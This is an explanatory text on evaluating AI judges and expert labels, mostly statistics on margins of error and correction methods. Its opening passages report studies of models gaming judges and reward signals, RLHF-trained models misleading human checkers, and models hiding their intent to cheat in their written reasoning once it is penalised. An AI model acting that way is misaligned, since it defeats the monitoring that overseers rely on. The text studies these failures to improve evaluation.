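A score from an AI judge can rise because of how an answer looks. If a judge has a strong position bias, the order of the answers affects its verdict, and a determined author can exploit much more than order. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that answered every instruction with the same irrelevant text, which they had designed to exploit the format of the judge's own instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a judge compares each response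 with another model's, the null model had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%.

Responses can also fool a judge without being so deliberately designed to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges often accepted responses that contained only punctuation or a stock opening phrase, even though the judges had the correct answer to compare them with. A model trained with rewards from such a judge can discover by accident that these responses are rewarded. After the team retrained a judge on examples of empty responses marked as wrong, it rejected nearly all of them. Evaluators can test a judge without retraining it by mixing empty, irrelevant and formulaic answers into the validation sample and reporting how many the judge passes. Current judges may be harder to fool, but the test is easy enough to repeat for each one.

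Human graders can also give higher scores to answers that are more convincing but no more correct. Many developers train models on human approval, often through a reward model that predicts which responses people will like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects answers that people have only a few minutes to check. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

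Later work by Wilson and colleagues suggests one reason learned rewards cause problems. In their comparison, an off-the-shelf reward model's errors shared a direction across questions much more than those of majority votes did. Reward models tend to give higher scores to certain kinds of response, including confident ones, whatever the question. The effect on a single training step was small (0.982 on the scale where 1 is the direction of true labels), but errors that share a direction don't cancel out over a long run.

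Researchers can detect this by comparing approval with correctness, before and after training, on questions that have known answers, as Wen and colleagues did. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, the labels have become less valid, even if annotators agree with one another as much as before. For questions without known answers, the nearest substitute is fresh labels from experts who have more time and whose approval played no part in the training.

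Written reasoning can change in the same way when it affects the reward. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a model penalised for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat kept cheating but hid its intent. Google reports a similar effect from one of its training runs in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A count of admissions in the written reasoning would have shown a large improvement, although much of the change was in what the model wrote down.

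Baker and colleagues advise against strong training pressure on written reasoning, and Google cites its run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there. That policy keeps the traces more useful as evidence but doesn't make them faithful, so evaluators also need a check that doesn't rely on the trace, such as examining the finished work for signs of a shortcut. Rewarding high coherence scores would probably also make traces less useful as evidence, since deleting a contradiction from a trace is easier than correcting the reasoning behind it.

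### Adjusting the test until agreement looks good

Agreement can also rise when neither the model nor the judge improves, because the evaluator chooses which cases to count. Suppose three experts label 100 traces. They agree unanimously on 70 and split 2 to 1 on the other 30. A judge matches the majority on 66 of the 70 and 18 of the 30, so the agreement rate is 84%. If the evaluator drops the split cases as "unclear", the rate rises to 94%. Reporting the unanimous cases separately may be reasonable, but they are the easy ones, and the judge will be used on both kinds.

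Merging labels into coarser categories can also raise the score. This is sensible if the finer distinction doesn't matter, as in the study of how models respond to objections, but not if the evaluator merges labels only after seeing a disappointing figure and then reports only the higher one. Setting a threshold without specifying the statistic, as in the humanitarian reports study, similarly leaves the evaluator free to choose whichever statistic gives the better result.

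Tuning a judge on the items used to test it is harder to notice, because each step looks like ordinary improvement. Suppose a team tries ten wordings of a rubric, and a judge using any of them would agree with experts 80% of the time in the long run. On a sample of 100 traces, chance moves each result by about 4 points in either direction. If the ten results varied independently, the best would show about 86% agreement on average. In practice, the wordings would give many of the same verdicts, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still disappear on new traces. The same applies to choosing the cut-off above which a score counts as "sound". Golovneva and colleagues' cut-offs for spotting damaged traces failed when applied to a different dataset.

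The choice of statistic can change a conclusion even when every figure is accurate. Wilson and colleagues report how much 20 steps of training improved one model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| | Reward from majority votes | Reward from true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | +23.7 points | +26.2 points |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers | +2.6 points | +9.9 points |

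Majority votes gave 90% of the benefit of true labels on the first measure and about a quarter on the second. Wilson and colleagues report both, but a paper that reported only single answers could claim that labels hardly matter.

Average accuracy can also rise while a model gets worse at many problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while models trained on their own votes. Overall, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Comparing these figures is somewhat unfair, because a problem counted as newly solved only if the model could not solve it at all at the start, while a drop in accuracy was enough to count as getting worse. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems, yet average accuracy rose from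 43.9% to 52.1% because the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. For the strongest of the three models, less than 1% of problems on this benchmark got worse and less than 1% went from unsolved to solved.

The best protection is to choose the rubric, items, cut-off and statistic on one set of labels, then report agreement on another set not used for those choices. If evaluators fix the judge and the test before anyone looks at the second set, chance is as likely to make the result too low as too high. Shafayat and colleagues applied the same principle to early stopping, choosing the stopping point on one set of problems and measuring accuracy on others. Evaluators should also say how many versions they tried and which items they left out, and publish the full table of verdicts so that readers can calculate other statistics.

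A held-out set is a fair test only for the first decision that depends on it. If the team sees a poor result, rewrites the rubric and tests again on the same traces, those traces have become tuning data, and the next test needs new traces labelled by experts.

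## What a fixed number of expert judgments can establish

Most protections against a misleading score need fresh labels from experts, which are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites prices of up to $500 an hour for labels from oncologists. An evaluator may therefore have only 50 or 100 labelled traces, and has to work out which claims those labels can support.

### What the sample stands for

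Suppose an AI judge matches the experts' majority label on 90 of 100 traces. The evaluator might want to use this result for claims about different things:

| Claim about | What the claim requires |
|---|---|
| these 100 traces | nothing more, since it is a count |
| new traces of the same kind | a random or otherwise representative choice of traces |
| what other experts would say | a representative choice of experts, and enough of them to show how much they differ |
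| other subjects | evidence from those subjects |
| problems too hard for the experts | some other way of checking, since the experts' labels are unreliable there |

Statistical methods can extend the count to new traces and other experts, but no formula covers the last two rows of the table. If the evaluator picked short traces because experts read them faster, the result applies to short traces. Similarly, three experts from one department represent that department better than they represent their profession.

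A large number of traces can't make up for a narrow choice of raters. Liu and colleagues had several small AI judges mark thousands of medical answers. According to one judge's marks, one model recommended seeing a doctor more often when questions were vaguely written than when they were detailed. Another judge's marks showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. More answers would have made each result more precise without resolving the conflict.

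### The margin of error on one percentage

If a judge matches the experts on 45 of 50 traces, its agreement rate is 90%, but another 50 traces would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could matter. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of random samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for percentages. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of traces and z = 1.96, it is:

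$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 45 matches out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. For 90 out of 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%, so doubling the number of traces narrows the interval by only 30%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a simpler method. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions, and advises researchers to report a standard error with every score. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation, and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

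$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this method makes small samples look more precise than they are. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the simpler formula when n is large. They simulated tests of up to 100 questions with models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which both came close to the stated 95%.

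A shortfall of 2.5 points would rarely change a conclusion. The simple formula is much worse near 0% and 100%, where a good judge or model is likely to score. If a judge matches the experts on all 50 traces, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 50 traces are enough to prove the judge perfect. The Wilson interval is 93% to 100%.

Kappa has a wider margin of error when flaws are rare. An approximate standard error is:

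$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}}{1-p_e}$$

In the two earlier samples of 100 traces with 90% agreement, kappa was 0.80 (approximate 95% interval 0.68 to 0.92) when half the traces were unsound and 0.44 (0.12 to 0.77) when a tenth were. The second interval runs from "slight" to "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, so an evaluator can't usefully label that judge.

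### Rare failures

If experts find no serious flaw in 50 traces, serious flaws may still be fairly common. A model with serious flaws in 6% of its traces has a 0.94<sup>50</sup>, or about 4.5%, chance of producing 50 clean traces in a row. The 50 traces therefore rule out rates above roughly 6% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing 3 by the number of clean traces approximates this limit well. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean traces, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

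These figures assume that the experts notice every serious flaw. If they notice only half, 50 apparently clean traces are compatible with a flaw rate of nearly 12%.

If 10 of 100 traces are unsound and a judge flags 9 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, but the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. The evaluator can narrow the interval by collecting more unsound traces, for example from harder problems. That sample would no longer show how common flaws are, so the evaluator needs a separate random sample to estimate that.

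### Comparing two judges or models

Detecting a small difference takes far more labels than most people expect. Suppose one judge matches the experts on 85% of traces in the long run and another on 90%. A study's power is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power, with a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, the number of traces needed is about:

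$$n = \frac{7.85 \times V}{d^2}$$

Here d is the difference, 0.05, V measures the chance variation, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk. If each judge marks its own sample, V is 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.2175. Each sample then needs about 680 traces, or about 1,360 in total.

Comparing two judges takes far fewer expert labels when both mark the same traces. The experts then label each trace only once, and traces that both judges get right or both get wrong no longer add to the variation. If b is the share of traces that only the better judge gets right and c is the share that only the worse judge gets right, V is b + c − (b − c)<sup>2</sup>.

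| Design | Only the better judge right | Only the worse judge right | Traces experts must label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | – | – | 1,360 |
| Same traces, independent errors | 13.5% | 8.5% | 680 |
| Same traces, similar errors | 8% | 3% | 340 |
| Same traces, very similar errors | 6% | 1% | 210 |

Pairing also helps when comparing two models on the same questions, although experts then have to label two traces per question. In an example by Miller, the two models' scores have equal variance across questions and a correlation of 0.5, so pairing halves the variance of the difference. Detecting a 3-point difference still takes about 730 questions. Miller gives 969 because of an error in calculating the variance.

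Researchers often work with too few judgments. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites a finding by Card and colleagues that standard language test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

### Several ratings of one problem

The calculations so far assume that each rating comes from a separate problem. Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of 20 problems and has an expert rate all 200 traces. Some problems are easy and others hard, so ratings of the same problem tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.3, the ratings carry as much information as this many independent ones:

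$$\frac{200}{1 + (10-1) \times 0.3} \approx 54$$

This is the effective number of votes from the jury theorem, applied to ratings within each problem. Adding more traces from the same 20 problems would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. With one trace from each of 200 problems, it would be 200.

The correlation in this example is realistic. The MGSM test asks the same 250 school maths questions in ten languages, and Miller reports that allowing for this repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The effect was greater on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error there was about three times the naive one, so the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

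Researchers often seem to understate their margins of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40% to 60% too small, though ignoring repetition is only one possible cause. Miller's recommended standard correction is also unreliable in very small samples. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

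### The limit set by the number of experts

Ratings by the same expert also tend to be alike, because some experts are more lenient than others. Suppose experts in a field would pass 80% of a model's traces on average, but individual experts' pass rates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.08, or 8 points. If an evaluator picks three experts at random, the differences in leniency alone give their average a standard error of:

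$$\frac{0.08}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.046$$

Having the three experts read more traces would not remove this error. Even with 10,000 traces, the 95% interval for the profession's average pass rate would extend about 9 points either way. It would be more than twice as wide if the evaluator had to estimate the spread in leniency from the same three people. Reducing the standard error due to leniency to 2 points would take 16 experts.

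A standard deviation of 8 points between experts' pass rates seems plausible. In HealthBench, the physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in labels, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 6.5 points at a pass rate of 77%. The three clinicians in Afrasyab's study differed more, with pass rates from 52% to 70%.

Leniency matters less when the same experts rate two models. An expert who passes too many traces from both will still get the difference about right, just as a faulty bathroom scale can still measure weight loss. She will get the difference wrong if she is lenient towards only one model, perhaps because she likes its style.

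### More traces or more experts?

An evaluator who can afford 300 labels has to choose how many traces to include and how many experts to hire. In the example with an 80% pass rate, the variance of a single label is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, 0.0064 (the square of 0.08) comes from leniency. Suppose that 0.08 comes from lasting differences between traces and the remaining 0.0736 from everything else, such as misreadings. If J experts share L labels of N traces evenly, the standard error of the overall pass rate is:

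$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0064}{J} + \frac{0.08}{N} + \frac{0.0736}{L}}$$

| Experts | Traces | Labels per trace | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 300 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 300 | 1 | 2.7 |

With three experts, tripling the number of traces lowers the standard error only from 5.6 to 5.1 points. Using ten experts instead of three, still with 100 traces and 300 labels, lowers it to 4.1. But ten experts who all read the same 30 traces give a less precise estimate than three who read 100. The best way to estimate an overall rate is to have many experts label different traces.

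The table doesn't account for the work of recruiting and training each new expert, or for the fact that a single label per trace doesn't show where experts disagree. A sensible compromise is to give most traces one label and a random subset several labels.

Published research mostly concerns the number of labels per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models, one that matched human raters perfectly and one that was slightly worse. The simulations were based on real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and tweets about jobs. For each total number of labels, the study varied how many labels each item got and checked whether a statistical test could identify the better model. The next table shows the smallest total that worked at one level of difference between the models, with the best number of labels per item in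 brackets.

| Ratings | Comparing majority labels | Comparing the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

The best design depended on the measure. Comparisons of majority labels usually worked best with many items and one or two labels each, although job tweets with 12 possible labels were an exception. Comparisons of the full spread of opinion needed many labels per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, says that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. That advice suits an evaluator who wants to know how divided experts are about an argument, but not one who only wants to know how often a judge matches the majority label.

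Other studies also disagree about whether to spread a fixed number of ratings over more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per document gave more stable results than studies with two ratings per document on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item.

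The recommendation to collect more than ten labels per item is also less certain than it looks. In the *Forest vs Tree* simulations, the models gave as many responses per item as the human raters did, so some of the benefit of more labels may have come from sampling the models more often, which costs little. The team acknowledges that it has not checked the results by collecting new ratings.

The simulations also treated every label as if it came from a new person. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for the same raters labelling many items. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of labels needed to compare models by majority label rose from 500 to 2,500, and the number needed for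 some other measures doubled. This supports recording who gave each label, because the correction can't be made without that information.

Choosing the traces carefully can also stretch a budget. The method that Unell and colleagues propose for measuring how well a judge's scores correlate with people's has four steps:

1. Several other AI models score all the traces, and a program calculates how well the judge agrees with them overall.
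2. The program draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the experts can afford to label.
3. It keeps the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure.
4. The experts label that subset, and the evaluator calculates the judge's agreement with them.

On average, the estimates were 18.7% closer to the true figure than those from a single random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. It assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with the judge is also typical of how people agree with it. Ordinary confidence intervals don't apply directly, because they assume a random sample. The method also doesn't address the problem of having too few experts.

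### How many experts researchers use

Panels are usually small. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, counted the human experts in 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges:

| Human experts | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

The 36 studies that used experts had a median of three. HealthBench had the largest panel, with 262 physicians. Three experts may be enough to show that a rubric is workable or that a judge makes obvious mistakes. But if leniency varies as much as in the example above, three experts can't establish a pass rate that other experts would reproduce to within a few points. The 13 studies without experts can't show how well their judges match human experts.

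Small studies sometimes report perfect agreement. *MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-mini to score reasoning traces about mental health. An experienced counsellor and an evaluator trained in psychological measurement scored traces separately, then settled their differences by discussion. GPT-5-mini's score for logical coherence matched their agreed score on all 70 traces, which gives an agreement rate and a kappa of 1.

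If the 70 traces are a random sample, the Wilson interval for agreement is 95% to 100%, so the judge might still differ from the agreed score on one trace in 20. The interval for catching incoherent traces could be much wider. For example, if only five of the 70 had lost points for coherence and the judge caught all five, the interval would be 57% to 100%.

Before discussion, the two evaluators had given the same coherence score to only 85% of traces in a larger set of 100. In one case, a speaker called a strong football performance a "terrible game". One evaluator took off a point because the trace repeated this view as fact, and the other did not. If discussion always settled on one of the two original scores, the evaluators' own scores would have matched the agreed ones about 92.5% of the time on average. A judge with the same match rate would have only about a 0.4% chance of matching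 all 70.

The judge may really have tracked the agreed scores better than either evaluator did, or the 70 traces may have been easier than the other 30. As in any study of this kind, the evaluators may also have known the judge's scores when they settled their differences. Hiding those scores until the discussion is over would rule this out. The result is also unusual for this judge, which matched the agreed scores for three other qualities on the same traces only 69% to 86% of the time, with kappas between 0.43 and 0.48.

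### What a small sample does well

Small samples are useful for finding kinds of failure. If a flaw occurs in 10% of a model's traces, a random sample of 50 has a 99% chance of containing at least one example. For a flaw in 5% of traces the chance is 92%, and for one in 1% it is 39%. A single example doesn't show how common the flaw is, but once an expert identifies a flaw, such as ignoring exceptions in contracts, others can look for it in many more traces.

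A few failures can also refute a claim that a model is nearly perfect. If 99% of a model's traces were sound, a random sample of 50 would contain three or more unsound ones only 1.4% of the time. In a real case, Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 faulty reference answers. The Wilson interval for the share of faulty answers is 10% to 25%, so if those questions were typical, the answer key was far from perfect.

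Detecting a large difference also takes few labels. If experts would pass 60% of one model's traces and 90% of another's, about 30 traces from each are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. An evaluator comparing two very different prompts or models can therefore start with a small sample and collect hundreds of labels only if the results are close and a small difference would matter.

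## Combining a few expert judgments with many machine judgments

When a difference is too small for a few dozen expert labels to detect, an AI judge can add some precision because it can grade thousands of traces for little money. But its verdicts contain errors, and grading more traces doesn't remove them. An evaluator can correct the judge's overall figure by having experts label a random sample of the same traces and measuring how their verdicts differ from the judge's.

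A judge's uncorrected scores can even rank models backwards. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, which are right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 others, and model B is right on those 80 and 15 others. Model A matches the judge on 95 questions, the 80 they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong, while the more accurate model B matches it on only 85. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such a judge reverses the whole ranking if every model is right on all the questions the judge gets right.

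### The prediction-powered estimate

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the judge's average and adds the average gap between experts and judge. If experts label n traces and the judge grades those and N others, the estimate is:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on the } N \text{ traces} + \text{average of (expert} - \text{judge) on the } n \text{ traces}$$

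A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 2,000 traces. On 100 further traces, the judge passes 80 and the experts pass 77. The experts' average score is 3 points lower than the judge's, so the estimate is 80% minus 3 points, or 77%.

If the labelled traces are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. Its variance is:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\text{Var(judge)}}{N} + \frac{\text{Var(expert} - \text{judge)}}{n}$$

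The first term almost vanishes when the judge grades thousands of traces. The second depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree, and only more expert labels can shrink it. With a poor judge, it can be larger than the variance of the experts' labels alone. Evaluators can avoid this by taking a weighted average of the prediction-powered estimate and the experts' own average. The best weight on the prediction-powered estimate is:

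$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov(expert, judge)}}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var(judge)}}$$

Suppose the judge passes 95% of sound traces and catches 70% of flawed ones, and 77% of the traces are sound. These are the standard errors with 100 expert labels and 2,000 other traces:

| Method | Standard error (points) | Expert labels that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 4.2 | 100 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 3.4 | 155 |
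| Weighted average, λ = 0.69 | 3.1 | 181 |

The judge's own average has a standard error of only 0.9 points, but it is about 3 points too high.

### When a judge can save at most half the labels

Even if the judge grades unlimited traces, each expert label can count for at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail verdicts and randomly chosen labels. For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.47, so the limit is 1.9.

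A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a machine judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. If experts pass 90% of traces and a judge passes 90% at random, they agree on 82% and the judge's pass rate is exactly right, but its verdicts have zero correlation with the experts'. The evaluator doesn't know that the judge's pass rate is right, and checking it takes as many expert labels as measuring the pass rate directly.

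Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge can save at most half the expert labels if its agreement with them is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true pass rate. In that case, the judge agrees with the experts no more often than it would by passing everything. It must therefore raise at least as many false alarms as it catches flaws, so at most half of the traces it flags are really flawed. Let g be the share of traces that are flawed, k the share the judge flags, f the share of flawed traces it catches, and P the share of flagged traces that are flawed. For a judge that flags flawed traces more often than sound ones:

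$$\rho^2 = \frac{P-g}{1-g} \times \frac{f-k}{1-k}$$

The first fraction is at most P, which is at most one half, and the second is at most 1. So ρ² is at most one half, and each expert label counts as at most two labels. Requiring at least 50% agreement excludes judges that are wrong often enough to be informative.

A judge therefore becomes less useful as the model it grades improves. Here is a judge that is right nine times in ten on both sound and flawed traces:

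| Flawed traces | Agreement | ρ² | Most that one expert label can count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.07 | 1.1 |

The condition holds in the last two rows. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on a knowledge benchmark and on MT-Bench, the limit exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the limit stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the evaluated model.

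The condition compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's pass rate, not their general ability. The result therefore doesn't show that a weaker model can never save many expert labels when judging a stronger one, though it is sometimes read that way. If checking a trace is much easier than writing one, a weaker model may agree with experts often enough to save more than half the labels. Nobody has shown that checking conceptual arguments is that easy.

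### Planning the number of expert labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same reasoning into a planning formula. Let n* be the number of labels that experts alone would need, N the total number of traces the judge grades, and R² an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. Rearranged, the formula for the number of expert labels is:

$$n = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}$$

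If experts alone would need 200 labels, and a judge with an R² of 0.70 grades 2,000 traces, then 65 expert labels are enough. Having the judge grade more traces can't reduce the number of expert labels below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. The judge in the running example, with an R² of 0.47, would reduce the 200 labels only to 112.

The main risk is that the pilot overestimates R². If an evaluator plans for an R² of 0.70 and collects 65 labels, but the true value is 0.47, the result will be only as precise as 119 expert labels. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or trying a range of values.

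Experts can also label more of the traces where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. In Kim's example, the judge grades 500 traces of each of two kinds, with an R² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. Matching the precision of 200 expert labels alone takes 94 expert labels, 33 of the predictable kind and 61 of the other. Labeling equal numbers of each would take about 101, so an uneven split saves few labels unless the judge's quality varies greatly between kinds.

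### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Another method uses the expert labels to estimate the judge's two error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. If the judge passes a share a of sound traces and catches a share f of flawed ones, its overall pass rate y is aθ + (1 − f)(1 − θ), where θ is the true share of sound traces. Solving for θ gives:

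$$\theta = \frac{y + f - 1}{a + f - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of all traces, and is known to pass 95% of sound ones and catch 70% of flawed ones. The corrected estimate of the share of traces that are sound is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. The denominator is Youden's J, and the smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies any error in the three input rates.

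The correction depends on how precisely the error rates are estimated. If the 70% comes from 14 of 20 flawed traces, its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Putting those limits into the formula gives corrected rates of 65% and 81%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two figures. The uncorrected 80% lies inside that range, so 20 flawed traces are too few to show that the judge was too lenient. With 80 flawed traces and the same 70%, the range would shrink to between 72% and 80%.

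In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to make the correction more stable by estimating the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges that are plausible given the expert labels. This adds a small bias but reduces random variation. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped traces by the judge's confidence.

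### Certifying that flaws are rare enough

Sometimes an evaluator needs only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether fewer than 25% of a model's traces are flawed. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a test for this from the judge's error rates:

1. Experts label a small sample, which gives estimates of a and f.
2. The evaluator converts the limit L on flawed traces into the share the judge would flag at that limit, L′ = (1 − a) + (a + f − 1)L.
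3. The evaluator lowers L′ by a safety margin. For a 5% risk of certifying a model that should fail, with n<sub>1</sub> flawed and n<sub>0</sub> sound traces in the expert sample, the margin is:

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{N} + L^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{n_1} + (1-L)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_0}}$$

4. The model passes if the judge flags less than L′ minus the margin on the N traces that only it has graded.

Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of certifying a bad model is at most the chosen level plus a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes. They call this strict control, but they don't put a number on the remainder, so the theorem doesn't ensure a risk of at most 5% with 20 flawed traces. In their experiments, though, the risk stayed near or below 5%.

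Using the judge doesn't always make certification easier. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the evaluator has 2,000 machine-graded traces, 100 expert-labelled traces (20 flawed and 80 sound), and the judge that passes 95% of sound traces and catches 70% of flawed ones. The model then passes only if its corrected flaw rate is below 16.7%, while a standard test using just the 100 expert labels would pass it at up to 17.9%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 22.7%, so most of the gap between 16.7% and the 25% limit comes from having to estimate those rates.

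Feng and colleagues give a condition under which their test beats using expert labels alone, and this judge does not meet it. In their experiments, prediction-powered tests usually had more power than theirs, probably because prediction-powered tests also use the expert labels to estimate the flaw rate directly. The advantage of estimating error rates is that an evaluator learns whether the judge is missing flaws or raising false alarms.

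### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Corrections keep the experts in the calculation. Many researchers would rather know whether a judge is good enough to replace them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether the judge represents the annotators as a group about as well as one of them does. It needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items:

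1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, compare how closely the judge and the absent annotator match the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well, and the share on which the annotator does. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, which is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
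4. Repeat for each annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is, so it is largest when the judge is compared with experts. Suppose that on 100 traces the judge matches the other experts better than one expert does on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge clearly wins with a margin of 0.2, even though it did worse more often than better, but it doesn't win with a margin of 0.1. In Calderon and colleagues' data, almost all models failed with margins under 0.05 and almost all passed with margins over 0.3. A pass is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers fixed and justified the margin in advance.

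Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a successor in November that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It checks whether swapping one human label for the judge's reduces agreement within a panel by more than a small amount:

1. Draw a random sample of the items with replacement, as many as there are in the dataset, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a second panel by replacing one label per item, chosen at random, with the judge's.
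3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels.
4. Allow the mixed panel's alpha to be lower by 10% of the human disagreement, which is one minus the human alpha. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's may fall to 0.56.
5. Repeat the draw 300 times. The judge passes if the mixed panel stays within the margin in at least about 95% of the draws.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each judge could use the best of five prompting methods. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because it takes the best of several attempts. Results varied greatly by task. With the default prompt, all 11 judges passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. On one image dataset with trustworthy labels to check against, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as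 people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

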